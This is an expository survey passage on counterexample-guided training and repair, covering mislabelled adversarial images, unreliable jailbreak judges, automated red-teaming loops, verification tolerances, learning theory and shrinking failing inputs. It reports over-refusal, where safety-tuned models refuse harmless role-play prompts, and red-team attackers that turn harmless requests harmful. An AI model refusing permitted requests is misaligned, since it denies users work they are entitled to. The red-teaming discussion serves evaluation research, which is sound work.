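A limit of 0.4 is extreme, but Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found the same problem at smaller ones. They used small colour photographs and the usual limit of 8/255, about 3% of the pixel range. Their best classifier got 73.71% of 10,000 attacked photographs right. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then looked at the 2,629 it got wrong, and based on their answers the team classed 727 as no longer recognisably showing the original object. For 39% of those,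 most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the classifier. Leaving out the 727 raises the classifier's score to 79.49%.

The ratings came from only three members of the research team and covered only test images. But Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary results in which the attacks used for training also produce invalid images. They cite earlier research in which altered images fooled people more easily if the attacked classifier was robust. So the share of bad counterexamples probably grows as training succeeds, because it removes the genuine failures and leaves the images that nobody could label correctly.

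Some labels are wrong before anyone alters the image. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a collection of photographs that are difficult for classifiers, and finds that choosing images because models fail on them raises the share of labelling errors. Training that concentrates on a model's failures will therefore concentrate on these errors too. With the original labels, 22 models that match images with text scored 3.7 points below what their accuracy on ordinary photographs would predict, but with corrected labels they scored 2.1 points above it. On the half of the collection where people had made all the corrections, the models improved from 12.5 points below to 8.4 below, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

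### Judges that mislabel replies

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with the majority view of three human annotators on 596 replies. A purpose-built classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. The other judges were general-purpose language models. Their flags were correct 81% to 94% of the time, but they caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful replies. These three were small open models with an untuned prompt, so a stronger judge may well do better.

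A false alarm from the judge trains the defending model away from a reply that was fine. A miss is worse if the training loop rewards the model whenever the judge finds no harm, because the model is then rewarded for a harmful reply.

False alarms also accumulate when an attacker makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, an attacker that tries 500 prompts on a perfectly safe model has a better than 99% chance of at least one reported success. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers at the Technical University of Munich and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, ran five attacks on four open models. One attack made up to 10,000 attempts per request. The researchers had people label 6,642 of the replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The labelers considered 5,205 of them (78%) harmless.

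When the researchers gave four other judges an equal mix of harmful and harmless replies from this collection, the judges told them apart only slightly better than chance. The test was hard because one judge had already flagged every reply as harmful, and it doesn't measure how many harmful replies that judge missed. But these are the replies that a training loop would use as counterexamples. In one comparison, the attack that made the most attempts had the highest success rate according to the judge and the lowest after correction for false alarms. The researchers also followed several attacks as they improved their prompts, and people didn't rate the later replies as clearly more harmful than the earlier ones.

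### Attackers that cheat and models that refuse

An attacker can also win by changing the task. In some loops, a second attacker has to make the defender refuse a harmless request, and the easiest way to do this is to make the request harmful. The refusal is then correct, but the loop records a failure and trains the defender to comply. GPT-Red's automatic checks guard against attackers that break the rules.

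Other attackers sometimes refuse to write an attack. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one model plays both attacker and defender. When that model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it refused to write 25.27% of the attacks sampled in the middle of training. A variant modified to remove its tendency to refuse still refused 7.21%. A refusal breaks no rule, but it uses up an attempt without testing the defender.

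Even genuine counterexamples can teach a model the wrong behavior. If the written specification only forbids harmful replies, a refusal always satisfies it, so the model can fix every counterexample by refusing anything that resembles an attack. It may then also refuse harmless requests with unusual wording, which is called *over-refusal*. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures this on harmless prompts that use role-play or hypothetical framings to look like attacks, and reports that an 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time.

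### Defences and what they cost

The easiest way to check a reported counterexample is to run it through the model again. It may fail because verification treats numbers as exact, whereas computers round them. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes translating networks from an annual competition between neural-network verifiers into ordinary C code and replaying the counterexamples. Of 208 specifications that verifiers had reported as violated, two had no counterexample that still worked.

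The competition has struggled to decide what counts as a violation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports one set of results with a tolerance of one millionth, because the same input could give different outputs on different hardware. But Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a tolerance can turn a specification that holds into one that fails. One verifier could then prove the original specification while another refuted the version with the tolerance, and both would count as correct.

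The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly within the set the specification permits. The organisers then compute the output with a fixed version of the software. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the verifier still gets its points, but its answer can't overturn another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases still depend on the software they chose. Such a check would add very little computing time to a training loop, but discarding a spurious counterexample leaves the learner with neither a new constraint nor a proof.

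For images and text, re-checking usually means paying people to do it. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) trains a classifier both on alterations that should preserve the label and on alterations that should change it. The researchers found that the earlier algorithm for making the second kind assigned wrong labels, so they used labels from people instead. They got good results against both kinds, provided they trained on both at once rather than one after the other.

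Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used an automated detector with 89% accuracy and had experts confirm its findings, which yielded 47 vulnerabilities from a budget of 1,000 prompts. Experts can check a list of that length, but not every attack in a reinforcement-learning run. Gao suggests multiplying the reported attack success rate by the share of the judge's flags that are correct. This makes the reported rate more accurate but doesn't identify which examples were wrongly flagged, so it doesn't help with training. Using several judges doesn't reliably replace human review either. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous about some kinds of request and still wrong.

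Validity rules are meant to prevent bad counterexamples before the search produces them. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing altered photographs on people, excludes photographs that show several objects, because a classifier that switches from one correct label to another hasn't failed. The first round of filtering, which included this rule, cut 50,000 photographs to 39,394. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), the attacker that provokes refusals is instructed to stay faithful to the harmless intent of the original request. Such an instruction is easy to add, but an attacker rewarded only for refusals has an incentive to ignore it. Enforcing the rule requires another judge, which makes its own errors, and a strict rule may also exclude attacks that a real person could have used.

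The usual defence against over-refusal is to mix in harmless requests, as Bullwinkel and colleagues do. Ordinary ones are too easy to test where the model starts refusing, so *DACE* (2026) has the attacker rewrite them to look suspicious while keeping them innocuous. Including harmless requests takes training time away from harmful ones, and each harmless request needs a helpful answer for the learner to imitate. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* gets these answers from the model itself by sampling four replies to each prompt and keeping one that isn't a refusal.

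This worked for 91% of the prompts. If every reply had the same 17.5% chance of being a refusal, all four replies to a prompt would be refusals for only about one prompt in a thousand. The actual figure was 9%, so the refusals must cluster on particular prompts. The method drops those prompts because they have no helpful answer, even though they are where the model most needs correcting.

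## Small counterexamples and short lists of them

Programmers hunting a bug usually look for the smallest input that triggers it, because a small input contains less that is irrelevant to the bug. In *Are There Good Mistakes?*, Jha and Seshia (2014) proved that a searcher that always returns the smallest counterexample doesn't let a loop find programs that it couldn't find otherwise. They extended the analysis to more kinds of searcher in 2015. Small counterexamples can still save a lot of time, but how much depends on what the learner does with them.

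### What a loop can find at all

Jha and Seshia represent a program by the set of behaviours it allows, such as pairs of inputs and outputs. They number all possible behaviours in order of size, so every candidate becomes a set of whole numbers. In each round the learner receives a positive example, which is a number in the target set. If its candidate contains numbers that the target doesn't, the verifier also returns one of those as a counterexample. The verifier returns nothing if the candidate only leaves out members of the target, but the learner will eventually see the missing members as positive examples.

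The learner succeeds if, after finitely many rounds, it proposes only the target. It doesn't have to detect that it has finished. The *power* of a kind of counterexample is the set of classes in which some learner succeeds for every target. A learner can try every candidate in a finite class one at a time, so kinds of counterexample differ in power only on infinite classes.

An ordinary verifier returns *arbitrary* counterexamples, while a verifier for *minimal* counterexamples always returns the smallest. *Constant-bounded* counterexamples must be smaller than a fixed number, much as some software checkers examine only runs up to a fixed length. *Positive-bounded* counterexamples must be smaller than the largest positive example so far, which imitates testers who alter a correct run of a program to look for bugs. A bounded verifier returns nothing if no counterexample is below its limit.

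Jha and Seshia also distinguish learners with unlimited memory, which keep every example, from learners with finite memory, which keep only their current candidate and a limited amount of other information.

### Why minimal counterexamples add no power

A learner with an ordinary verifier can find the minimal counterexample itself. Suppose the verifier returns 40, so the smallest counterexample is 40 or less. The learner goes through the members of its candidate in increasing order and proposes each one as a single-element set, such as {0}, then {1}, then {2}. The verifier returns a number only if it is outside the target, so the first number returned is the smallest counterexample.

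From there, the learner can do what a learner with a minimal verifier would do. The search takes at most 40 extra proposals, and the learner only needs to remember how far it has got, so the argument also works with finite memory. The search requires a verifier that will check one-number sets even if the class doesn't contain them.

The proof concerns what a learner can learn, not how quickly. In an example from the 2014 paper, the target is the square with corners at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and the candidates are all rectangles on a grid of whole numbers. The size of a point is its distance from the centre. Suppose the learner knows that the centre belongs to the target and always proposes the largest region that fits its examples, starting with the whole grid. Four minimal counterexamples, (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), determine all four sides. An ordinary verifier might instead return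 (0, 1000), then (0, 999), and so on, so that the learner needs 999 counterexamples to find the top edge alone.

The learner could avoid this by testing single points in order of distance. The nine points of the square would get no response, and the tenth proposal would return a minimal counterexample. In this case the extra proposals save far more rounds than they add, but the search takes a long time if the smallest counterexample is very large.

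### What size limits lose and gain

Limiting counterexamples to a fixed size reduces what a learner can learn. Suppose the target is either the set of all whole numbers or that set with one number missing. With an ordinary verifier, the learner proposes the full set. If a number is missing, the verifier has to return it, because it is the only counterexample. A verifier limited to numbers below 1,000 returns nothing if the missing number is 5,000. Positive examples can't show whether a number is missing either, because at any point infinitely many numbers haven't appeared yet.

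This family comes from the 2014 paper, which uses it to show that positive examples alone are sometimes not enough. For constant bounds, Jha and Seshia use a different family, in which each target consists of all the numbers above some $i$. That family doesn't demonstrate a loss. The bounded verifier can't distinguish its targets when $i$ is beyond the verifier's limit, but the smallest positive example still identifies the target, and the limit doesn't affect positive examples.

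The example for positive bounds has the same gap. Each target is a set $\{0, 1, \dots, i\}$, so every counterexample is larger than every positive example and the bounded verifier returns none. The learner can still succeed by proposing all the numbers up to the largest positive example it has seen. The bound does hurt the learner if the family also includes the set of all whole numbers. An ordinary verifier reveals whether the target is the full set as soon as the learner proposes it. With a positive-bounded verifier, the learner can learn only from the positive examples. If these can repeat, it never finds out whether the target stops at the largest number seen so far.

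More surprisingly, a positive bound can also let a learner with finite memory identify targets it otherwise couldn't. Jha and Seshia's example uses powers of 2 and numbers that are three times a power of 2. The target is either an infinite set of powers of 2, which its smallest member identifies, or a finite set with at least one multiple of 3. As long as the learner sees only powers of 2, it keeps the smallest and proposes the infinite set that starts there. Suppose it sees 2, 8 and then 12. Because 12 is a multiple of 3, the target must be finite, and the learner now needs the 8 as well, but it has kept only the 2.

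A positive-bounded verifier lets the learner recover them. The learner proposes single numbers that no target contains, such as 5, 7, 9 and 13. The verifier returns 5, 7 and 9, which are below 12, but not 13, so the largest positive example must be 12. The learner then tests the smaller numbers that could be in the target, which are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. The verifier returns all of them except 2 and 8, so those two belong to the target. An ordinary verifier would also return 13 and every larger wrong number, so the learner couldn't tell from its answers where to stop testing.

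The verifier in effect stores the largest positive example for the learner. A learner that could store that one extra number itself could manage with ordinary counterexamples. According to Jha and Seshia, a positive bound never adds power when the learner has unlimited memory, because the learner can imitate the bounded verifier. It removes each oversized counterexample from its candidate and queries again until it gets one that is small enough.

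### How few counterexamples are enough

In a finite class every kind of counterexample eventually leads to the target, so what matters is how many the learner needs. The most helpful searcher imaginable would know the target and choose the shortest list of examples that leaves no other candidate standing. The length of that list, for the target that needs the longest one, is the *teaching dimension* of the class:

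$$TD(\mathcal{C}) = \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \ \min_{\tau \in T(c)} |\tau|$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the class, $c$ is a possible target and $T(c)$ contains every list of labelled examples that only $c$ fits.

Suppose a class has 100 candidates, one for each threshold from 1 to 100, and each candidate answers yes to every whole number from its threshold upwards. Two examples are enough to identify the threshold 37, namely no for 36 and yes for 37. Most thresholds need two examples and none needs more, so the teaching dimension is 2. A learner that always proposes the middle remaining threshold may need six counterexamples from a hostile searcher.

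Jha and Seshia show that, in the worst case, a loop needs at least as many examples as the teaching dimension. If a loop could always identify the target from fewer examples, those examples would form a shorter list that only the target fits, which contradicts the definition of the teaching dimension.

The argument assumes that the correct candidate is identified by examples alone, but a verifier also confirms when a candidate is correct. Suppose we add the empty set to the class of 1,000 singletons. To identify the empty set by examples, a teacher has to show that all 1,000 points are negative, so the teaching dimension is 1,000. But a learner that first proposes the empty set, as the halving algorithm does, needs at most one counterexample. The lower bound therefore applies to loops that continue until only one candidate fits the examples, and a loop with a verifier can sometimes stop much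 earlier.

The teaching dimension is at most the number of candidates minus one, because one example is enough to exclude each rival. The class with the empty set reaches this maximum. Even when a short list exists, finding the shortest may be impractical. Each input rules out some set of wrong candidates, and the searcher wants the fewest inputs that together rule out all of them. This is the minimum set cover problem, which Jha and Seshia use to prove that minimising the number of queries is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

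### When the length of a counterexample adds to the cost

So far, a counterexample has counted as one example however long it is. In *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987), Angluin gave an algorithm, L*, for which length matters. L* learns a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one letter at a time, moves between a fixed number of states and accepts or rejects the string at the end. Besides proposing automata, the learner can ask whether the target accepts a particular string, which is called a *membership query*.

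L* keeps a table whose rows are beginnings of strings and whose columns are endings. Each cell records whether the target accepts the beginning followed by the ending. If two beginnings give different results for some ending, they must lead to different states. L* adds every beginning of a counterexample as a new row, so a counterexample of 1,000 letters can add 1,000 rows. Each of those rows, and each of its one-letter extensions, needs a membership query for every column.

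If the target has $n$ states, the alphabet has $k$ letters and the longest counterexample has $m$ letters, L* makes at most

$$(k+1)\,\bigl(n + m(n-1)\bigr)\,n$$

membership queries. With ten states and two letters, the bound is 270,300 queries for counterexamples of 1,000 letters. If a wrong candidate has at most nine states, it disagrees with the target on some string of at most 17 letters. A searcher that always returns the shortest counterexample therefore reduces the bound to 4,890. It doesn't reduce the guaranteed number of counterexamples, which is at most $n-1$ in either case, because each one reveals at least one new state.

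Rivest and Schapire (1993), in *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences*, removed most of this work by changing the learner. Their algorithm replaces the beginning of the counterexample with the table's string for the state the candidate reaches after reading that part, then checks whether the target accepts the result. Replacing nothing gives the correct answer for the counterexample and replacing the whole string gives the candidate's wrong answer, so somewhere in between, replacing one more letter changes the answer. The learner can find such a point by binary search.

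For 1,000 letters this takes about ten membership queries. The part of the string after the cut splits one of the candidate's states in two, and the learner only has to add this ending to the table. The total number of membership queries is of order $kn^2 + n \log m$. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 300 queries for counterexamples of 1,000 letters and 240 for counterexamples of 17, so searching for the shortest counterexample no longer helps much.

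### Shrinking a failing input

In software testing, the searcher often does this extraction before the learner sees the counterexample. Property-based testing tools generate random inputs until one breaks a stated property, and the first failing input is often large and messy. *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)* (2026) describes the usual remedy, *shrinking*, which looks for a smaller input that still fails. Shrinking takes time away from trying new inputs, so a tool with a fixed budget may explore less of the input space.

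The classic shrinking algorithm, *ddmin*, cuts a failing input into chunks and tries leaving some out. If the remainder still fails, it becomes the new input. If no remainder fails, the algorithm tries again with finer chunks. It normally stops when removing any one small piece would make the failure disappear, but the result isn't necessarily the smallest failing input.

Shrinking can also turn a genuine counterexample into a spurious one. *Programmable Property-Based Testing* (2026) gives the example of testing C compilers. The generator produces only C programs with a defined meaning, but deleting parts of such a program may leave one for which the language standard allows any result. Compilers can then disagree without either having a bug. Some tools avoid this by shrinking through the generator, which keeps the input valid but often produces substantially larger inputs.

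### Language models that repair code

A language model that repairs a program from a failing test is the learner in a counterexample loop, and it has to find the relevant part of the test in its prompt. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair*, tested how much shrinking the failing input helps. They collected 200 faulty programs from 20 programming-contest tasks, each program with a failing input, and the median input was larger than 1 MB. For each task, a language model wrote a shrinking script based on ddmin. The scripts succeeded for 95% of the programs and removed 89.1% of the input on average in those cases.

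One of the faulty programs was supposed to compare two sorted lists, but it stopped when it reached the end of either one, so it never checked the rest of the longer list. A small model given the original 3 MB input added a superficial check that didn't fix the fault. When the model was instead given a three-line input that failed in the same way, it added the missing loop, and the program passed every test.

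Four models each had ten attempts at every program. The table gives the share of programs that at least one attempt fixed.

| Model | No failing input | Full input | Shrunk input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 8.5% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 20.0% | 19.0% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-Plus | 59.0% | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.5% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

The full input made three of the four models worse and didn't help the fourth. Shrunk inputs helped every model, but only by 0.5 to 5.5 percentage points over no input. The paper's headline improvement of 53.8% is the relative difference between 6.5% and 10.0%. For DeepSeek-V3, the strongest model, the gain over no input was one program out of 200. All four models are now old, so current ones may gain even less.

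Qwen2.5-Coder's results suggest that the problem is the extra text. When Yang and colleagues added the full input to a prompt that already had the shrunk one, the model's score fell from 25.5% to 19.0%. The comparison is a little unfair to large inputs, though, because the system cuts the middle out of inputs that are too long for the prompt. Prompts with full inputs averaged only 30.6 KB, so they must often have contained only fragments of a large counterexample.

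The smallest failing input isn't always available either. One fault appeared only when the items in the input had large identification numbers. The shrinking script renumbered them from 1, which made the program stop failing, so the script stopped without shrinking anything. Yang and colleagues fixed this by having the script restore the original numbers whenever renumbering hid the fault.

In *PGS*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared short and long counterexamples without shrinking any. For each faulty program, they collected a pool of failing inputs and gave the model the shortest, the median or the longest, measured in tokens, the units of text a language model reads. On easy contest problems, the shortest input raised the average success rate of three models by 13.2 points and the longest by 9.1. On the five other collections, which included harder contest problems and faults from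 real software projects, the shortest input was better than the longest by only 0.4 to 1.8 points.

So most of the benefit came from having any counterexample. Even the longest inputs here helped on every collection, unlike the full inputs that Yang and colleagues used, probably because the inputs here were much smaller to begin with. Choosing the shortest from an existing pool takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even for a small gain.

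How the loop describes a failure may matter more than the size of the counterexample. On hard contest problems, He and colleagues report a success rate of 28.1% without feedback and 32.0% when the model saw the failing input with the expected and actual outputs. The rate rose to 36.2% when they presented the same failure as a breach of a general rule, such as that a sorted list must never decrease. The rule gives the model information about every input, not only the one that failed.

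A very small counterexample can hide the general pattern. *SEDCoT* (2026), which uses language models to translate COBOL programs into other languages, removes duplicate failures and shrinks the rest before the final repair. According to the paper, shrinking too early can steer the model towards overly specific fixes. If the shrinking algorithm checks only whether the program still fails, it may produce an input that fails for a different reason, and the prompt then no longer includes an example of the original fault.

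Liu and colleagues, who had language models infer regular expressions, instead made each counterexample cover more strings. Where several characters lead to the same next state in the verifier's automaton, the verifier merges them, so `S[0-9]#run` stands for the ten strings from `S0#run` to `S9#run`. They call the result a *clustered* counterexample. On 21 patterns with two levels of nested repetition, the system found 18 with clustered counterexamples and 10 with individual strings. With three levels, it found 16 with clustered counterexamples and 11 with individual strings. They ran each pattern only once, but clustering also helped on their second collection.

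The counterexamples account for most of the system's advantage over ordinary prompting. The ordinary prompts contained up to 3,000 random labelled strings. The counterexample loop started from at most eight strings and added up to 250 counterexamples in each of at most 12 rounds, so the two methods could use about the same number of examples. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and without the inner loop that checks and corrects proposals, the system still solved 23.8% and 68.5% of the hardest tasks in the two collections. It kept 59% and 84% of the full system's gain over ordinary prompting. With GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the full system solved 85.7% of the hardest tasks in the first collection.

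Liu and colleagues didn't compare short strings with long ones, but their clusters give the model information that shrinking can't. The cluster for `S2#run` is slightly longer than the string itself, but it shows that any digit could replace the 2, which deleting characters wouldn't show.

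## The worst violation compared with any violation

A searcher can also choose counterexamples by how badly the model fails on them. Jha and Seshia define a minimal counterexample by an ordering, and Boetius and colleagues point out that the worst violation is minimal if the ordering is by severity. Jha and Seshia found that minimal counterexamples do not let a learner solve more problems than arbitrary ones do, but their learner can propose candidates just to get information from the verifier. In the basic repair loop, the learner always proposes the best candidate that fits the counterexamples found so far, so the loop can run forever if the verifier returns any violation instead of the worst one.

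### Measuring severity

An *optimal* verifier always returns the most severe violation, the input for which the satisfaction function is most negative. An *early-exit* verifier is also complete, but it stops at the first violation it finds.

Severity depends on the satisfaction function as well as on the model. Suppose the digit reader is given two pictures of a 7. On the first, 7 scores 0 and 1 scores 2. On the second, 7 scores 0, while 1 and 9 both score 3. The remaining digits score far lower on both. If we subtract the highest rival score from the score of 7, we get −2 for the first picture and −3 for the second, so the second failure is worse. If we first convert the scores to probabilities with a softmax and then do the same subtraction, we get −0.76 and −0.46, so the first failure is worse. Both functions are valid because each is negative exactly when the reader scores another digit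 above 7.

### Two runs of the one-parameter example

Boetius and colleagues point out that the specification's infinitely many constraints amount to a single one, that the lowest value of the satisfaction function must not be negative. An optimal verifier finds the input where the function takes that lowest value. In the one-parameter example, $\theta - x$ must not be negative for any $x$ from 0 to 1, and the learner starts with $\theta = 0$ and raises it only as far as it must. The worst violation is at $x = 1$, where the output is −1. Correcting it requires $\theta \ge 1$, so the learner proposes $\theta = 1$. This satisfies the constraint for every input, so the loop ends after one correction.

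An early-exit verifier may instead return $1/6$, then $1/4$, $3/10$, $1/3$ and so on. The $N$th counterexample in this sequence is

$$x^{(N)} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{N+2}$$

and the learner responds each time by setting $\theta$ to the same number.

| Round | Candidate $\theta$ | Input returned | Its severity | Severity of the worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 5/6 |
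| 3 | 1/4 | 3/10 | 1/20 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 3/10 | 1/3 | 1/30 | 7/10 |
| 98 | 0.4899 | 0.49 | 0.0001 | 0.51 |

Every input in the sequence is a violation, so the verifier is working correctly. But $\theta$ only approaches $1/2$, and even $\theta = 1/2$ would fail on half of the inputs. The returned violations become milder and milder, although every round also has a violation with a severity above $1/2$.

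This sequence is as unhelpful as the hostile searcher's answers in Angluin's model. If the verifier picked at random among the inputs that currently fail, each correction would on average halve the distance to the right answer, and after ten corrections the average distance would be below 0.001. The loop still wouldn't end, because the chance of drawing exactly $x = 1$ is zero. On a real computer, even this sequence must end, because there are only about a billion 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0 and 1. Solar-Lezama and colleagues' synthesis loop ends for a similar reason. Boetius and colleagues note that such results don't carry over to infinite input sets. Another remedy is to require a little slack in each correction.

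If the learner fully minimises $J$ in each round and the loop ends, the result is optimal as well as correct. The last candidate has the lowest $J$ of all candidates that satisfy the constraints on the list. Any model that meets the whole specification also satisfies those constraints, so it can't have a lower $J$. This holds whichever violations the verifier returned. A learner that takes gradient steps may stop at a worse candidate, and if the verifier then finds no violation, that proves only that the candidate is correct.

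### Models whose worst violations lie at corners

Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop always ends for some simple models if the verifier is optimal. Suppose the satisfaction function is linear in the input, and the input set is a *polytope*, a bounded region with flat sides such as a box. A linear function changes at a constant rate along any straight line, so it reaches its lowest value at a corner. An optimal verifier can therefore always return a corner, and a polytope has only finitely many corners.

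Once a corner is on the list, every later candidate satisfies the specification there, so no corner can be a violation twice. If the worst input the verifier finds is a corner already on the list, the lowest value is at least zero and the loop ends. The number of corrections therefore can't exceed the number of corners.

The proof works for any $J$ and covers linear regression, linear support vector machines and deep linear networks, which have several layers but no non-linear steps between them. It doesn't apply to an early-exit verifier. The one-parameter model is linear and its input set has only two corners, 0 and 1, but the endless sequence includes neither.

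The proof also covers single neurons. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output isn't linear, but it never switches between rising and falling as we change one input and hold the others fixed. If the satisfaction function behaves this way and the input set is a box, we can start from any worst violation and move one input at a time to an end of its range, always in the direction that doesn't raise the function. Once we have moved every input, we are at a corner where the violation is just as bad.

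A box with $n$ inputs has $2^n$ corners, so the number of corners is finite but can be very large. For a picture of 784 pixels, it is about $10^{236}$. The result is most useful when there are few inputs, as Boetius and colleagues show with linear models that predict a number's position in a sorted list of 190,000 integers. Each model has one input, and each part of its specification bounds the error over an interval. An interval has two corners, so the researchers wrote constraints for both ends of every interval and solved the whole problem at once instead of in a loop.

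When the permitted error was 100 positions, the direct method produced a correct model in 72% of 100 cases, compared with 58% and 30% for two existing repair loops. With a permitted error of 150 positions, the figures were 97%, 94% and 77%. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the loops, because Boetius and colleagues limited them to two and five rounds. But the direct method finds a solution whenever one exists, apart from a small allowance for rounding, so essentially no linear model could have met the stricter specification in the other 28% of cases.

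### Unbounded inputs

For neural networks with unbounded inputs, even the worst violation doesn't guarantee that the loop ends. Boetius and colleagues prove this with an example whose core has a single parameter. Write $[z]^+$ for $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The specification is

$$[\theta - x]^+ + [-\theta]^+ \ge 1 \quad \text{for every real number } x$$

and the learner minimises $J = [-\theta]^+$, which is zero for every $\theta$ that isn't negative.

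Suppose the learner starts with $\theta = 0$. The left side is then 0 for every $x \geq 0$, so all these inputs tie for the worst violation. If the verifier returns $x = 0$, the learner can satisfy the new constraint with $J = 0$ by proposing $\theta = 1$. The verifier can then return $x = 1$, the learner proposes $\theta = 2$, and both values can keep increasing forever. Each correction takes the learner further from the right answer, $\theta = -1$, for which the second term is 1 for every $x$. $J$ is 1 at that answer, but for any finite list of counterexamples, some large positive $\theta$ fits the list with $J = 0$.

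The published theorem uses a network with two parameters, which reduces to this example when one of them equals −1. Some runs on that network end, so the theorem shows only that ending isn't guaranteed. Boetius and colleagues doubt that a gradient-based learner would get far enough to run forever. The left side is flat around the worst violations, so the gradient there is zero and doesn't show the learner how to correct them. A learner that uses a logic solver could follow the endless run.

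The example works only because there is always a larger $x$. If the specification covered only inputs from 0 to 10, the loop would end by the time the learner proposed $\theta = 11$.

### Neural networks with bounded inputs

Most specifications for neural networks cover a bounded set of inputs, such as all slight alterations of a picture. Boetius and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that the loop ends in this case. The runaway sequence can't occur in a bounded set, but the argument about corners fails too, because a network's worst violation can lie anywhere in the set and can move whenever the parameters change.

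Suppose a network of two ReLU neurons computes $|x - \theta|$, and its output must be at least 0.1 for every $x$ from 0 to 1. The learner picks the $\theta$ closest to 0.5 that satisfies the requirement on all counterexamples so far. Its first candidate is 0.5, and the worst violation is at $x = 0.5$, where the output is 0. The next candidate, 0.4, has its worst violation at $x = 0.4$. The learner then tries 0.6, 0.3, 0.7 and so on, and the verifier returns a new input each time. Most of these inputs aren't corners, but the loop still ends because each counterexample rules out every $\theta$ less than 0.1 away from it. After 11 counterexamples, the learner reaches $\theta = -0.1$, which is correct.

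Mutapcic and Boyd (2008), in *Cutting-Set Methods for Robust Convex Optimization with Pessimizing Oracles*, give a general version of this argument. They study the same loop as a way to design systems, such as antenna arrays, that must work even if some physical quantities differ from their planned values. Their loop stops once the worst violation is no more severe than a tolerance $V$. Suppose that changing the parameters by a distance of 1 changes the satisfaction function by at most $G$ at any input. If a candidate violates the specification by more than $V$ at some input, every later candidate has to satisfy it there, so it must lie more than $V/G$ away. All the failing candidates are therefore at least that far apart, and only a limited number fit into a bounded region. For $n$ parameters in a region of radius $R$, the number is at most

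$$\left(\frac{2RG}{V} + 1\right)^n$$

The published bound has $R$ where this one has $2R$, because the published proof uses the radius of a ball where it should use the diameter. The two-neuron example shows that the factor of 2 is necessary. If $\theta$ can range from −0.1 to 1.1, then $R = 0.6$ and $G = 1$. For a tolerance just under 0.1, the example had 11 failing candidates, which is more than the 7 allowed by the published formula but within the 13 allowed by the corrected one.

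Mutapcic and Boyd write about convex problems, in which the learner's task is easy, but they note that the proof doesn't need convexity. They don't discuss neural networks, but a ReLU network meets the proof's conditions if its inputs and parameters are bounded and the satisfaction function is something like a difference between scores. So with an optimal verifier, and a learner that satisfies every constraint on its list, the worst violation eventually falls below any tolerance we choose. The argument doesn't show whether the violation reaches zero after finitely many rounds or only keeps shrinking. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) repeats that there is no general guarantee, and no later proof either way appears to have been published.

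The bound is far too large to use for planning. One of the small networks in Boetius and colleagues' experiments has 13,305 parameters, so even if $2RG/V$ were only 99, the bound would be $10^{26{,}610}$ rounds. In practice, loops end much sooner. Mutapcic and Boyd's loop set the weights of 40 antennas to within a tolerance of 0.0001 in 20 rounds, and the design was already very good after 10.

The proof works for any verifier that returns a violation more severe than $V$ whenever one exists, even if it isn't the worst one. In the one-parameter example with $V = 0.01$, such a verifier would have to skip the very mild violations in the endless sequence. Each correction would raise $\theta$ by more than 0.01, so fewer than 100 corrections would bring the worst violation down to the tolerance. An early-exit verifier with a severity threshold therefore has the same guarantee as an optimal one,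 without having to find the worst violation.

### Rounds and running time in experiments

To compare rounds with running time, Boetius and colleagues modified a verifier called ERAN to find either the worst violation or any violation, and used both versions to repair four kinds of network.

The *ACAS Xu* networks steer uncrewed aircraft away from collisions. Each takes five measurements of an encounter with another aircraft and scores five possible actions, and the action with the lowest score is its advice. The specification required that "clear of conflict", the advice to stay on course, never be the least recommended action when the other aircraft was far away and slow. The second kind of network was a small classifier of handwritten digits, and each repair had to make it withstand changes of up to 0.03 per pixel to 25 training images. Other networks looked up numbers in a database index,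 and a 20-neuron network predicted whether two particles would collide.

| Networks | Repairs attempted | Repaired using worst violations | Repaired using first violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 34 | 82.5% | 100% |
| Digit classifier | 50 | 96% | 100% |
| Database index | 50 | 92% | 92% |
| Particle collisions | 100 | 90% | 90% |

On the larger networks, the ACAS Xu networks and the digit classifier, the optimal verifier tended to take fewer rounds but more time. Its extra failures there came from a three-hour time limit. On the two smaller kinds of network, the running times were usually within 30 seconds of each other, and the failures occurred because the learner couldn't correct all the counterexamples it had. The median accuracy of the repaired networks differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between verifiers.

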